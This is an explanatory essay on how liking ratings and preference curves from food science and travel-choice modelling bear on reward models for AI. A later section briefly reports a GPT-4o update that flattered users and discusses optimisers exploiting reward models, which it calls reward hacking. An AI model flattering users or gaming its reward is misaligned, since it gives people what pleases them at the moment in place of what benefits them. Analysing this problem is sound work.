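The dislikers' averages can stand in for a small reward-modelling problem. Suppose a developer has data on weak solutions only, fits a curve, and lets an optimiser pick any strength up to 0.83 M. A straight line through the points at 0.05 and 0.21 M rises by 7 points over 0.16 M, so it predicts

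15.28 + (7.00 / 0.16) × 0.62 ≈ +42

at 0.83 M. The optimiser would pick that strength, and the dislikers would rate it at −16. They would have been better off with the strongest solution in the data, which they rated at +15.

Each row of the next table gives the least-squares fit of another curve to the dislikers' averages, and the last column gives the strength an optimiser would choose.

| Curve | Data | Prediction at 0.83 M | Choice |
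|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point, by concentration | 3 weakest | +43 | 0.83 M |
| Ideal point fixed at 0.25 M, by log concentration | 3 weakest | +10 | 0.25 M |
| Straight line, by concentration | 4 weakest | +7 | 0.05 M |
| Ideal point, by concentration | 4 weakest | −65 | 0.23 M |
| Ideal point, by log concentration | 4 weakest | −1 | 0.15 M |
| Ideal point, by rated sweetness | 4 weakest | −7 | about 0.19 M |
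| What the dislikers reported | | −16 | 0.21 M |

In the first row, the single-peaked form fits no better than a straight line. The three weakest solutions are all on the rising side, and liking climbs faster between the second and third than between the first and second. An ideal-point curve can't bend upwards, so its best fit puts the peak infinitely far away, which makes the curve a straight line.

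Borrowing the peak from another experiment works better. With the ideal fixed at 0.25 M, the value Iatridi and colleagues found in Britain, the same three points lead to a sensible choice, although the prediction at 0.83 M is still 27 points too high. The choice depends on borrowing the right value. With the American figure of 0.5 M, the optimiser would choose a strength at which the dislikers' liking has already dropped well below its peak.

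One observation past the peak makes a large difference. Every ideal-point curve fitted to the four weakest solutions leads to a choice between 0.15 and 0.23 M. The units affect the predictions much more than the choices. The curve based on concentration falls to −65, while those based on the logarithmic scale or people's own sweetness ratings are much more accurate. This agrees with an older experiment that Endrizzi and colleagues describe, in which Howard Moskowitz and colleagues sweetened a pudding, a cake, a cherry drink and plain water. People liked each of them best at about the same perceived sweetness, but not at the same concentration of sugar. So an ideal point is more likely to transfer between products if it is defined by sensation rather than concentration.

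The straight line through four points does better than the ideal-point curve by concentration on the prediction test, but worse on the optimisation test. At 0.83 M, the line's prediction is off by 24 points and the curve's by 48. An optimiser using the line picks the weakest solution, which the dislikers rated at 8, whereas with the curve it picks a concentration almost exactly equal to their favourite.

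### Other tastes, and curves with no peak

Endrizzi and colleagues gave 2,258 Italians four foods, each in four versions with increasing amounts of one ingredient. People rated their liking from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The last column shows how many people's liking rose with the sensation (a correlation of at least 0.5).

| Food | Sensation | Average liking, weakest to strongest | Liking rose |
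|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate pudding | Sweetness | Rises from 42.0 to 64.5 | 62% |
| Bean purée | Saltiness | Peaks at 60.8 in the second version, then falls to 39.3 | 12% |
| Tomato juice | Pungency | Falls from 58.4 to 48.3 | 22% |
| Pear juice | Sourness | Falls from 66.8 to 47.7 | 10% |

Average liking peaks only for salt. The minorities in the last column may partly reflect noise, because with four samples a person whose liking was random would reach a correlation of 0.5 about a quarter of the time. They are not all noise, though, since the people whose liking rose with pungency also reported liking hot peppers and spicy salami more than the others did. They also found the tomato juice less pungent, so for chilli some of the difference between people seems to arise in f, before liking.

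Spinelli, Prescott and colleagues (2021) used a similar chocolate pudding in *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* to sort 1,208 Italians into high likers of sweetness, moderate likers, and a group whose liking rose and then fell as sweetness increased. *Sensory perception and consumer acceptance of commercial and salt-reduced potato crisps* describes a similar split for crisps. Liking rose with saltiness in a group that made up 23% of the consumers, while the largest group cared most about crispness.

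A curve that only rises or only falls does not refute the ideal-point model, since the ideal may lie beyond the range tested. Iatridi and colleagues suggest that another study found falling curves in only 55 of 650 people because it stopped at 0.40 M. A valley, where people like a little and a lot but not a moderate amount, would count against a single peak. Valleys seem to be rare for sugar. In the British study, the researchers set aside only two of the 148 people for erratic curves. But because the model fits rising, falling and peaked curves equally well, a developer can learn very little from it about which of them to expect for a new attribute.

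### Changes over time

Each of these curves describes liking at one moment, but liking also depends on what a person has just had. Physiologists call it alliesthesia when the body's state changes how pleasant a stimulus is, as when food tastes better to someone who is hungry. Sensory-specific satiety is a narrower effect, in which people tire of the food they are eating more than of other foods. Iatridi and colleagues tried to limit such effects by using few samples and having people spit each one out. Hunger and thirst did not predict liking in their data, although some other studies have found that they do.

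In the ideal-point formula, these effects would make c or z depend on recent experience. Boredom with repetition would have the same form and may matter more than satiety for text. A reader may enjoy a goblin metaphor once and be sick of it by the tenth, but a reward model that scores each answer separately rates the tenth as highly as the first.

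## How far can ratings of liking be trusted?

Researchers draw curves of liking from people's ratings. Those ratings depend on liking itself, g, and on h, the step from liking to a rating. A fault in h can bend a curve or shift one group's curve relative to another's. Food scientists have been finding such faults since the 1950s, most of them in a single questionnaire.

### The 9-point hedonic scale

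A hedonic scale is a rating scale for how much someone likes or dislikes something. *Hedonic scaling* (Lim, 2011) traces the best-known one to a food institute of the US armed forces, which in 1947 wanted a method less cumbersome than paired comparisons. David Peryam and colleagues introduced the scale in 1952. People pick one of nine phrases, from "dislike extremely" through "neither like nor dislike" to "like extremely", and researchers score the phrases from 1 to 9. The scale has nine categories partly because of the width of the paper. Peryam later recalled that reliability tended to improve up to eleven categories, but eleven would not fit across official government paper (quoted in *A comparison of the labeled magnitude (LAM) scale, an 11-point category scale*, Lawless, Popper and Kroll, 2010).

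Averaging the scores makes sense only if the steps between the scale's phrases are equal. Thurstone and colleagues tested this in the 1950s and found the steps unequal. By then the scale was already popular, and nobody revised it.

People also avoid the ends of the scale. They hold back "like extremely" in case something better comes later, so according to Lim the nine-point scale works more like a seven-point one. This produces a ceiling effect, because once people rate two products at 8, they have hardly any room to show that one is better.

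Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point Scale*, warn that "like extremely" on the 9-point scale can mean systematically stronger liking in one group than in another. This makes comparisons between groups risky, even where the scale works well for comparing foods. It does not change whether a person's sugar curve rises or falls, as long as a higher number still means more liking. Averages across likers and dislikers are less reliable.

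Ratings alone make it hard to tell whether two cultures agree. Gupta, Torrico and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in Hedonic Responses, Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions of Consumers*, had 33 Asian and 29 Western consumers in Melbourne taste six yogurts. The two groups' liking ratings did not differ significantly in pattern, but the groups chose somewhat different emotion words and emojis. The liking scale may have missed a real difference. But the groups were small, and with many words and emojis to compare, a few differences would appear by chance.

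Converting ratings from different scales to a common measure can also introduce errors. In *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products*, Huey, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) reviewed 49 studies that used scales of various lengths. They divided each average rating by the top of its scale and counted 70% or more as good. An average of 3.5 on a 5-point scale is exactly 70%, so it passes. An average of 6.0 on a 9-point scale is at the same relative position, five-eighths of the way from bottom to top, but it comes to 67% and fails.

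### Correcting the steps with a model

One way to deal with unequal steps is to leave the questionnaire alone and estimate the steps from the answers. Ho (2019), in *A new approach to measuring Overall Liking with the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, did this with 90 people who each rated four of ten cured hams. For overall liking, the model is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = β − θ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that a person picks category k, β is how likeable the ham is, θ is how critical the person is, and τ_k is the threshold between category k and the one below it. This is a structured model of the answer stage, with the same log-odds form as Bradley-Terry.

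Suppose β is 1 and the threshold between "like moderately" and "like very much" is 0.5. When choosing between those two phrases, a lenient person with θ = −1 picks the higher one 82% of the time, and a critical person with θ = 1 picks it 38% of the time. The model can therefore account for one person's 7 meaning the same as another's 5. But it can't distinguish a harsh rater from someone who doesn't like ham, since both have a high θ.

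Ho found that the steps between ratings grew wider with distance from the neutral middle, but the corrected measures did not differ significantly from the raw scores. With only 36 ratings per ham, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

### Scales with measured labels

The other way is to measure the phrases first and build the scale around them. In 2001 Howard Schutz and Armand Cardello used Stevens's magnitude estimation, asking people to assign numbers to 44 phrases in proportion to how much liking or disliking each expressed. They then placed the nine familiar phrases along a line at the measured distances and added "greatest imaginable like" and "greatest imaginable dislike" at the ends. People can mark any point on this line, which is called the labeled affective magnitude (LAM) scale. The positions for the upper half,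 shown below, come from *Olfactory shifts linked to postpartum depression*, which used the scale for smells.

| Phrase | 9-point score | Position on the LAM scale | Step from the phrase below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither like nor dislike | 5 | 50.00 | 5.31 |
| Like slightly | 6 | 55.62 | 5.62 |
| Like moderately | 7 | 68.12 | 12.50 |
| Like very much | 8 | 78.06 | 9.94 |
| Like extremely | 9 | 87.11 | 9.05 |
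| Greatest imaginable like | none | 100.00 | 12.89 |

These positions agree with Ho's result that the steps next to neutral are small, though not with the steady widening after that.

Unequal steps between ratings can change which product has the higher mean. Suppose all 100 tasters like biscuit A slightly, while 60 feel neutral about biscuit B and 40 like it moderately. On the 9-point scale, A has the higher mean, 6.0 to 5.8. With the LAM positions, B does, 57.2 to 55.6.

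In 2009, Lim and colleagues used a similar method to build the labeled hedonic scale, whose ends stand for the most liked and most disliked sensations imaginable of any kind, not just foods. On a range from −100 to 100, "like very much" sits at 44 on this scale, while its LAM position converts to 56, presumably because the newer scale also has to cover everything else a person might enjoy. Including all kinds of sensations is meant to make ratings comparable between people. That works only if the best sensations different people can imagine are about equally good, which can't be checked with any rating scale.

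In practice the new scales have brought small gains. Lawless and colleagues collected earlier comparisons between the LAM scale and its predecessor, including these:

| What people rated | Measure | 9-point | LAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 food names | Pairs told apart, of 1,275 | 459 | 467 |
| 5 tasted foods | Variance in ratings due to the food | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Peanuts with a flavour defect | Pairs told apart, of 12 | 1 | 4 |

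The average ratings on the two scales correlated at 0.99 for the food names and 0.98 for the tasted foods. In a test of breakfast bars, the two scales did about equally well in the first round and the 9-point scale did better in the second. Lawless and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 302 people rated four kinds each of orange juice, crisps, cookies and ice cream. One group used the LAM scale, another the 9-point scale, and a third an 11-point scale with the LAM phrases. All three scales separated the juices, crisps and cookies, and none separated the ice creams.

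Part of the reason may be that people treat the line as a set of categories. Lim reports a study in which 50 of 100 people at one site and 65 of 100 at another marked the LAM scale only at its labels. Proper instructions largely stopped a similar habit with the labeled hedonic scale.

The exception is near the top of the scale. In Schutz and Cardello's data on food names, some pairs of well-liked foods differed significantly on only one of the two scales, and in about 86% of those cases it was the LAM scale. Lim likewise reports that the labeled hedonic scale resists ceiling effects much better than the 9-point scale, though Lim helped design the labeled scale. This matters for reward models because a system that has trained for a while produces mostly good outputs. If raters give nearly all of them an 8, the ratings contain little information about which are best.

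### Context effects

A rating also depends on what else the person has tried. In the nineteenth century, Fechner described hedonic contrast, in which people like something less when it comes with better things and more when it comes with worse ones. How people classify the items also matters. Lim describes experiments by Debra Zellner and colleagues in which people rated diluted fruit juices alongside full-strength ones. They liked the diluted juices less when the experimenters called everything "fruit juice" than when the diluted ones were called "commercial drinks".

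The psychologist Allen Parducci explained many such shifts with range-frequency theory. People stretch the scale to cover whatever range of items they meet, and they also try to use each category about equally often. Their ratings are a compromise between the two habits. If both count equally, the rating on a 9-point scale is

rating = 1 + 8 × (R + F) / 2

Here R is the item's position between the worst and best items in the session, from 0 to 1, and F is the share of the other items that it beats.

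Suppose the guest's true liking for a cup of tea is 50 on some inner scale from 0 to 100, and the host serves it with four other teas.

| True liking for the other teas | R | F | Rating of the same cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 70 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| 30, 70, 80, 90 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 10, 20, 30, 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| 10, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

In the last two rows the worst and best teas are the same, so the whole difference comes from how many of the other teas are good. Real ratings would probably change less than this, because words like "dislike" keep some of their meaning regardless of which other teas are in the set.

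These shifts can reverse the ranking of two items. In the session in the second row, the tea with a true liking of 70 gets a rating of 5.7, a full point below the 6.7 that the worse tea got in the first session. A reward model fitted to ratings pooled from both sessions would score the worse tea higher. Adding raters to the same sessions wouldn't help, since their ratings would all tend to shift the same way. Randomizing the order of the items evens out the effect of the preceding item, but not the effect of the whole set. Lim advises giving people warm-up samples, keeping the context the same across sessions, and treating the results as relative.

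Comparisons within a session avoid this particular reversal, which is an argument for the pairwise choices that most reward models learn from. But if people only choose between items, the data can't show whether they like any of them.

Comparisons don't remove every context effect either. Bruce Schneider and Scott Parker played listeners two pairs of tones and asked which pair differed more in loudness. The answers depended on the range of tones in the experiment, even though listeners gave no numerical ratings. Schneider and Parker suggested that the sensitivity of hearing adjusts to the range of surrounding sounds, which would put the effect in f.

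Dwight Riskey, Parducci and Gary Beauchamp found similar evidence when they varied how often people got weakly and strongly sweetened soft drinks. When weak drinks were more common, people rated the same drinks as sweeter and liked a lower concentration of sugar best. Context must therefore have changed something before the answer stage, to which Lim attributes range and frequency effects. It may have changed how sweet the drinks seemed. If it had only changed how people turned liking into numbers, the best-liked drink would still have got the highest number. So if a developer takes an ideal point from another experiment, it will partly reflect the mix of items served there.

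### From liking to eating and buying

Even a scale with none of these faults would record only how much someone liked a sample in a booth, but companies want to know what people will eat and buy.

Lawless and colleagues found that people tended to give their highest ratings to the type of product they said they usually consumed, such as orange juice with or without pulp. This shows the ratings reflect something stable. It is weaker evidence that ratings predict what people will consume, because the participants were reporting existing habits, and drinking juice with pulp for years may be why they like it.

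Kaneko, Toet and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluating Emotions Evoked by Food Experiences*, are more pessimistic. They cite two studies as evidence that liking ratings do not predict food choice accurately, and two more in which people's reported emotions improved the prediction. Booth (2023), in *"I like it!" Preference actions separated from hedonic reactions*, questions whether the 9-point scale measures pleasure at all. Peryam and colleagues called it a food preference scale, and Booth thinks "I like it!" expresses a readiness to choose the food. Someone who is ready to choose a food in a tasting booth may still not buy it in a shop, where it has a price.

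The largest gap between ratings and behaviour concerns attitudes rather than tasted liking. *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior* (Andrade and Bolini, 2026) reviewed 62 studies of sustainable food. Where people reported their own behaviour, the coefficient linking attitude to behaviour was about 0.40 to 0.50. In the only long-term study that used shop scanner data, it was 0.022. Andrade and Bolini describe the drop from 0.50 to 0.022 as a 95.6% decay, but the percentage means little because the two figures come from different studies with different measures. A single scanner study also can't establish how large the gap usually is. Still, people who report both their attitudes and their purchases can easily make the two agree, which they can't do when scanners record the purchases. Tasted liking may well predict purchases better, because enjoying a biscuit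 is more closely tied to buying it than approving of organic farming is to buying organic food.

Market success depends on much besides taste. Doan (2010), in *Determining a Sensory Model for Predicting Successful and Unsuccessful Products*, studied flavoured snacks from 15 countries using facts available before launch, such as familiarity, packaging, price and competition. A statistical rule based on those facts correctly classified 75.8% of the successes and 66.7% of the failures. A second model, based on trained tasters' descriptions, classified every product correctly. But it used nine factors, selected from many candidates, to classify only 34 products, so the perfect fit is not surprising.

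### New Coke

In April 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced the formula of its main drink with a sweeter one. In taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, the new drink had beaten both the old one and Pepsi. Customers protested, and in July the company brought the old formula back.

One explanation is that testers drank only a few sips, and a sweetness that people like in a few sips may become sickly over a whole can. In an ideal-point model, the ideal sweetness would fall as people drink more. Another explanation is that people were attached to the brand, which the blind tests had hidden. A third is that people resented losing the old drink. Testers chose which of two drinks they preferred, and choosing the new one did not mean agreeing to give up the old one.

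These explanations make different predictions. People who drank whole cans at home without knowing which was which should have stopped liking the new formula if the problem was testing with sips, but kept liking it if the problem was the brand. If resentment was the main cause, the new drink should have sold well once both were on sale. But the old formula outsold it by a wide margin, which suggests that resentment was not the only cause, although by then the publicity had damaged the new drink's reputation.

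Experimenters can measure a brand's effect directly. Kokthi, Thoma and colleagues (2022), in *Disconfirmation of Taste as a Measure of Trust in Brands*, had people in Tirana rate four bottled waters on a 5-point scale: first blind (B), then from the label alone (E, for expectation), and finally tasting with the label in view (F). The brand's share of the final rating is

α = (F − B) / (E − B)

If someone rates a water 3 blind, expects a 4 from the label and gives it 3.8 when tasting it with the label visible, α is 0.8. For the most preferred brand, people's ratings moved all the way to what they expected from the label. For less well-known brands, the ratings moved away from the expectation. Water has so little taste that a label can shift its ratings more easily than it could for cola, so this is probably near the upper end of a brand's effect. It still shows that an accurate blind rating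 can fail to predict how much people will like the same drink with its label on.

### Human feedback on AI systems

A person who compares two unlabelled chatbot answers is in much the same position as a taster with two unmarked cups. The person reads each answer once and usually doesn't have to live with the advice. Better scales would help with part of this. Let ρ be the correlation between how much people like an answer at the time and how much it benefits them later, and let reliability be the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in liking. If the rating errors are random, then

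correlation of rating with later benefit = ρ × √reliability

If ρ is 0.5, raising the reliability from 0.6 to 0.9, a far bigger improvement than the LAM scale has delivered, raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.47. Even a perfect scale would raise it only to 0.5. A reward model trained on better ratings would therefore do better on the prediction test, if that test is to predict more ratings. But in the optimisation test, a system trained against it could still exploit every difference between what people like at the time and what is good for them. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had this problem, even though users' clicks may have recorded quite accurately that they enjoyed the flattery.

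Asking people to think harder about their ratings may not make the ratings more reliable. Kaneko and colleagues describe an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people said whether they liked each of five posters and then took one home. Those who also had to explain their opinions were less satisfied with their chosen poster three weeks later. Asking raters to justify their choices could likewise make those choices worse, though judging a factual answer is less a matter of taste than picking a poster, and giving reasons may expose mistakes. A developer could test this by asking the same raters again after a few weeks, as Wilson and colleagues did.

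## Do structured or learned models better predict what consumers like?

Food scientists and transport planners have often compared compact statistical models with general-purpose learned ones on the same data. The learned models usually predict better, though sometimes only slightly. However, a model that predicts well can still be a poor guide to what to change.

### 250 Belgian beers

*Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues, 2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, including alcohol, acidity and over 200 flavour compounds. A trained panel of 16 people tasted the beers from black glasses and scored them on 50 attributes. The researchers also collected about 180,000 reviews of the same beers from RateBeer, a website for beer enthusiasts. They trained ten algorithms to predict the scores from the chemistry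 of 175 beers and tested them on the other 75.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test beers' scores that each model explained. A model with an R² of zero does no better than predicting the average every time, and a model with a negative R² does worse.

| Model | Panel scores | Online scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Lasso regression | 0.05 | 0.64 |
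| Random forest | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| XGBoost | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| AdaBoost | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Extra trees | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Support vector regression | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Partial least squares | −0.25 | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Linear regression | −4.13 | −11.02 |

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted the online scores best, while several tree-based methods tied on the panel's scores.

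Linear regression failed because the researchers gave it every pairwise interaction between chemical properties, more than 25,000 terms for 175 beers. It fitted the training beers perfectly but was useless on new ones. Lasso regression used the same terms with a penalty that sets most of their coefficients to zero, and it came second on the online scores. So for those scores, controlling overfitting mattered far more than replacing a linear formula with trees. The neural network, the type of model most reward models use, came second to last. Schreurs and colleagues suggest it needed more data.

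### What a model learns from online reviews

For overall appreciation alone, gradient boosting reached an R² of 0.67 on the online scores and 0.09 on the panel's. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.29, so they hardly measure the same thing. Price correlates with appreciation at 0.49 online and at 0.19 in the panel, which tasted blind. Yet the panel and the reviewers largely agreed on how bitter, sweet or alcoholic each beer was, so their disagreement seems to lie in g or h, not f.

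A model fitted to the online scores learns to predict how enthusiasts rate a beer when they know its name and usually its price. Price is not an input to the model, but the beer's chemistry can indicate it. Adding each beer's style to the inputs did not improve the predictions (R² was 0.66 with it and 0.67 without), probably because the chemical measurements already indicate the style. They may also indicate prestige. If reviewers give strong ales higher scores for being rare and expensive, the model will attribute the increase to alcohol and whatever else strong ales contain. Schreurs and colleagues suspect that low scores for alcohol-free beers inflated the importance of alcohol.

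The panel's scores are also an imperfect measure of liking. Averages from sixteen tasters are noisy, which lowers every correlation. Each session also served 5 to 12 beers of a single style. If tasters spread their scores across the beers in that session, as range-frequency theory predicts, a good lager would score about as high as a good strong ale, shrinking the differences between styles. Two reference beers in each session were meant to keep scores comparable. The gap between the blind and online correlations with price is consistent with a price effect, but panel noise and real differences in quality between styles could explain part of it.

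As with sugar water, either average can also hide groups with opposite tastes. Ohio State University's *Beer Flavor Preferences* (2025) describes some drinkers who want bold, complex beers and others who want smooth, subtle ones. *Online reviews can shape the food of the future*, the Belgian team's general-audience account of its work, adds that trained tasters can come to like a product while helping to develop it.

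### Adding the compounds to beer

Schreurs and colleagues then tested whether people would like a blond beer more if they added substances that most influenced the gradient boosting model's predictions. These included ethyl acetate (a fruity-smelling compound), lactic acid and alcohol, and the researchers also added a few substances that tend to accompany them. Trained tasters compared the altered beer with the original without knowing which was which, and significantly more of them preferred the altered one. The results were similar when the researchers left out the alcohol and when they altered an alcohol-free beer.

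In this small optimisation test, a model fitted to online scores led to a beer that people preferred blind. That is encouraging, because price and reputation could not have influenced their choice. But each test had only 20 or 13 judgements, so a significant preference needed at least 15 votes out of 20, or 11 out of 13. The tasters also found the altered blond sweeter, fuller and more intense, and they might have preferred any recipe that strengthened its flavour. The experiment had no comparison mixture chosen at random or by a rival model, so it can't show how much the gradient boosting model contributed.

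The doses were modest too. The paper gives the target in one place as the 95th percentile for the beer's style and in another as the style's average. Either would keep the beer within the range already on sale. The model's predictions would have been unreliable beyond that range. In the researchers' plots, predicted appreciation levelled off at high concentrations of each important compound and never fell. They point out that this is wrong, because too much ethyl acetate smells of nail polish, and too much methanethiol, another compound the model linked to higher appreciation, smells of rotten cabbage. An optimiser with no limit on the dose could therefore keep adding a compound until the beer was undrinkable.

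Brewers rarely sell beer with far too much of anything, so the data contained almost no examples of liking falling when an attribute became too strong. An ideal-point model can represent that decline, but the peak would have been as hard to locate as it was with the curves fitted to weak sugar solutions.

The study therefore can't show whether structured models predict liking better. It compared machine learning with standard statistical methods, of the kind food scientists also use for preference mapping, and none of these included a theory of perception. The researchers took logarithms of many concentrations, which resembles Fechner's law, but they did so because of how the measurements were distributed. A decision tree can make the same splits with or without the logarithm anyway, because it splits the data at thresholds. A proper structured model would turn concentrations into perceived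 intensities, allow sweetness and bitterness to mask each other, and give each sensation an ideal point.

### Random utility and conjoint analysis

Research on travel and purchases offers a closer contest, because one side has an explicit theory of choice. In a random-utility model, each option k has a utility

u_k = v_k + ε_k

where v_k depends on measured attributes such as time and price, and ε_k is random. People choose the option with the highest utility. If the random parts are Gumbel noise, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula for two options, then for any number of options

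P(k) = e^(v_k) / Σ e^(v_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the multinomial logit model. Analysts usually make v a weighted sum. Suppose each minute of travel costs 0.1 units of utility and each pound costs 0.5. A 30-minute bus ride for £2 has a utility of −4 and a 20-minute drive for £5 has −4.5, so 62% of people take the bus. If the fare rises by £2, the bus falls to −5 and its share to 38%. The weights also imply that people would pay 20p to save a minute.

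Conjoint analysis uses the same idea to design products. Researchers show people descriptions of products that vary in several attributes, such as a car's price, size and fuel, and record their choices or ratings. They then estimate how much each attribute adds to a product's appeal, which lets them predict demand for combinations nobody has made yet.

A neural network that predicts choices normally ends with the same formula for P(k) as the logit model, so the two share h. They differ in v, which the analyst specifies in the logit model and the network learns. Most of these comparisons therefore test whether a simple formula for v is good enough. They provide little evidence about psychophysics, because analysts usually make v linear in price or time for convenience, not on the basis of perception experiments.

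### How much accuracy the simple formula costs

In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) ran 6,970 experiments with 105 algorithms on travel data from the United States, London and Singapore. The choice models were only 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the best learned models. In the 35 earlier studies they tabulated, a choice model was never the sole top performer, although one tied with a neural network. But the researchers used standard formulas for their own choice models rather than tailoring the formulas to each dataset, as an experienced analyst would.

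Newer comparisons find a smaller gap between structured and learned models. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) compared five choice models with three learned models and tested them on people whose choices none of the models had seen. Its main measure was the log-likelihood, which is the training loss of a standard reward model with the sign reversed. The table shows how much the best model of each kind improved on basic logit.

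| Choices | Best other choice model | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccines, United Kingdom | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Train, car or a proposed fast line, Switzerland | 0.1% | 13.9% |
| Everyday trips, West Yorkshire | 4.3% | 2.1% |

On the Swiss data, the learned model raised the typical probability assigned to the option people chose from roughly 0.51 to 0.56. On the vaccine data, it gained 33% on the people it was trained on but only 3% on others. On the Yorkshire data, the best model was scobit, a choice model that lets the curve from utility to probability be lopsided. A small change to h therefore gained more there than having an algorithm learn v, although picking the best of several models on the test data slightly inflates both columns.

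In other recent studies, learned models also predicted choices about as well as structured ones or moderately better. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy for logit, a plain network and a network with a more structured utility. In *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024), a model that learned its own utility formula predicted 67.6% of travel choices, compared with 64.3% for one that experts designed.

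*ConjointNet* (2025) reports that a neural version of conjoint analysis predicted preferences between cars 7% more accurately than the traditional method. The two methods ranked cases from likely to unlikely about equally well, so most of the gain may come from a better cut-off between yes and no. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) found a clearer advantage for neural networks over linear regression, still the most common method, but it tested them on simulated people whose preferences the researchers had designed.

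### Theory with a network added

Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, built a hybrid model that adds a network's utility to a theory's:

v = (1 − δ) v_theory + δ v_network

They fitted the theory first and then trained the network to correct it, with δ between 0 and 1 setting the balance between the two. They tried this with random utility for travel choices in Singapore, prospect theory for gambles, and hyperbolic discounting for choices between sums of money at different times. The table shows accuracy on test data.

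| Choices | Theory alone | Network alone | Hybrid | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 50.6% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 0.008 |
| Gambles | 69.2% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 0.9 |
| Money sooner or later | 56.7% | 71.2% | 77.6% | 0.05 |

The hybrid clearly beats theory alone. Its lead over the network is less certain because the researchers compared 26 values of δ on the test data itself. The 1.2-point lead on about 1,650 travel choices could easily come from chance and that selection. The 6.4-point lead on delayed money is harder to explain that way, though it shrank to 2.8 points with a deeper network.

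The network also has a serious weakness that accuracy doesn't measure. On the travel data, it picked the right option more often than the theory did, but it was so confident when wrong that its average log loss was 2.86, compared with 1.25 for the theory and 1.24 for the hybrid. This was worse than the 1.61 it would have scored by giving all five options equal probability.

A network can make up for a small weight δ by producing larger numbers. This casts doubt on Wang, Mo and Zhao's interpretation of a small best δ as a sign that the theory is nearly complete. With gambles, a δ of only 0.00001 raised accuracy from 69.2% to 75.6%, so δ can't be the network's share of the explanation. It probably acts more as a restraint on the network's training.

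To measure robustness, the researchers trained each model on clean data, altered the inputs in the test set slightly, and checked how often the model still predicted the original choice. In one type of alteration they added random noise. In the other two, which computer scientists call adversarial attacks, they moved every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction would do the most damage. The simplest attack is

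x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its inputs. Random noise made little difference to any model. Under attack, the travel network started out more accurate than the logit model but fell well behind once ε passed 0.03 standard deviations. The hybrids for travel and delayed money held up better than the networks, though no better than the theories alone.

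Prospect theory was an exception. It was less robust than the network because it assumes that people greatly exaggerate tiny chances of winning. This assumption makes its curve almost vertical near zero, so a very small change in the stated probability changes the prediction a lot.

These attacks test whether small changes to real data can sharply change a model's predictions. Reward hacking can exploit that sensitivity, but it can also happen far from the data, where these attacks don't reach. A model can also score well on this kind of robustness by ignoring its inputs. In Singapore, a model that always predicted the most popular way to travel would be right 44.8% of the time, and no attack could lower that.

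A structured model can also use a biased learned model as an input. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at randomised prices. Their "digital twins", AI models of each participant, predicted purchases 30% of the time, while the people said yes 44% of the time. The twins' answers still improved a logistic model of demand because they drew on personal details that the demand model lacked.

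### When the price goes up

Researchers can't observe what people would have done at a price they never faced. But *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026), which deals with supermarket sales, points out that they can still check whether a model predicts the right direction of change, since a higher price should reduce sales (the law of demand). A logit model satisfies this law as long as its weight on price is negative, which an analyst can easily check. With a neural network, nobody may notice that the model violates the law for some people or prices.

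Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, tested this on trips by car, by public transport, and on foot or by bicycle. They compared a logit model, a plain network, and networks that they trained with a penalty for breaking the law of demand. In one version, the training loss was

loss = −log P(actual choice) + λ Σ max(0, ∂v_k/∂cost_k)

so the network paid a price, set by λ, wherever a higher cost raised an option's utility. In the hardest test, they trained the models on cheaper trips and tested them on the fifth of trips with the highest driving costs.

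The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choices people made. Its last two columns show how often each network predicted that a higher cost would make someone less likely to choose an option. For the logit model, that figure was always 98% or more.

| Test | Logit | Plain network | With penalty | Right direction, plain | Right direction, with penalty |
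|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 10,000 trips | 49.0% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 89% | 98% |
| London, 10,000 trips | 50.5% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 95% | 99% |
| Chicago, 1,000 trips | 46.7% | 47.2% | 47.3% | 66% | 99% |
| London, 1,000 trips | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 90% | 99% |
| Chicago, costliest trips | 36.3% | 50.8% | 55.8% | 32% | 92% |
| London, costliest trips | 52.2% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 19% | 98% |

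The logit model transferred worst. On Chicago's most expensive trips, it was barely better than giving each of the three options a one-third chance. One likely reason is that it subtracts as much utility for the fortieth dollar as for the first, so it greatly underestimates the chance that people will drive when parking and tolls are expensive. A curve that flattens as cost rises, like Fechner's, might have transferred better, but the researchers did not try one.

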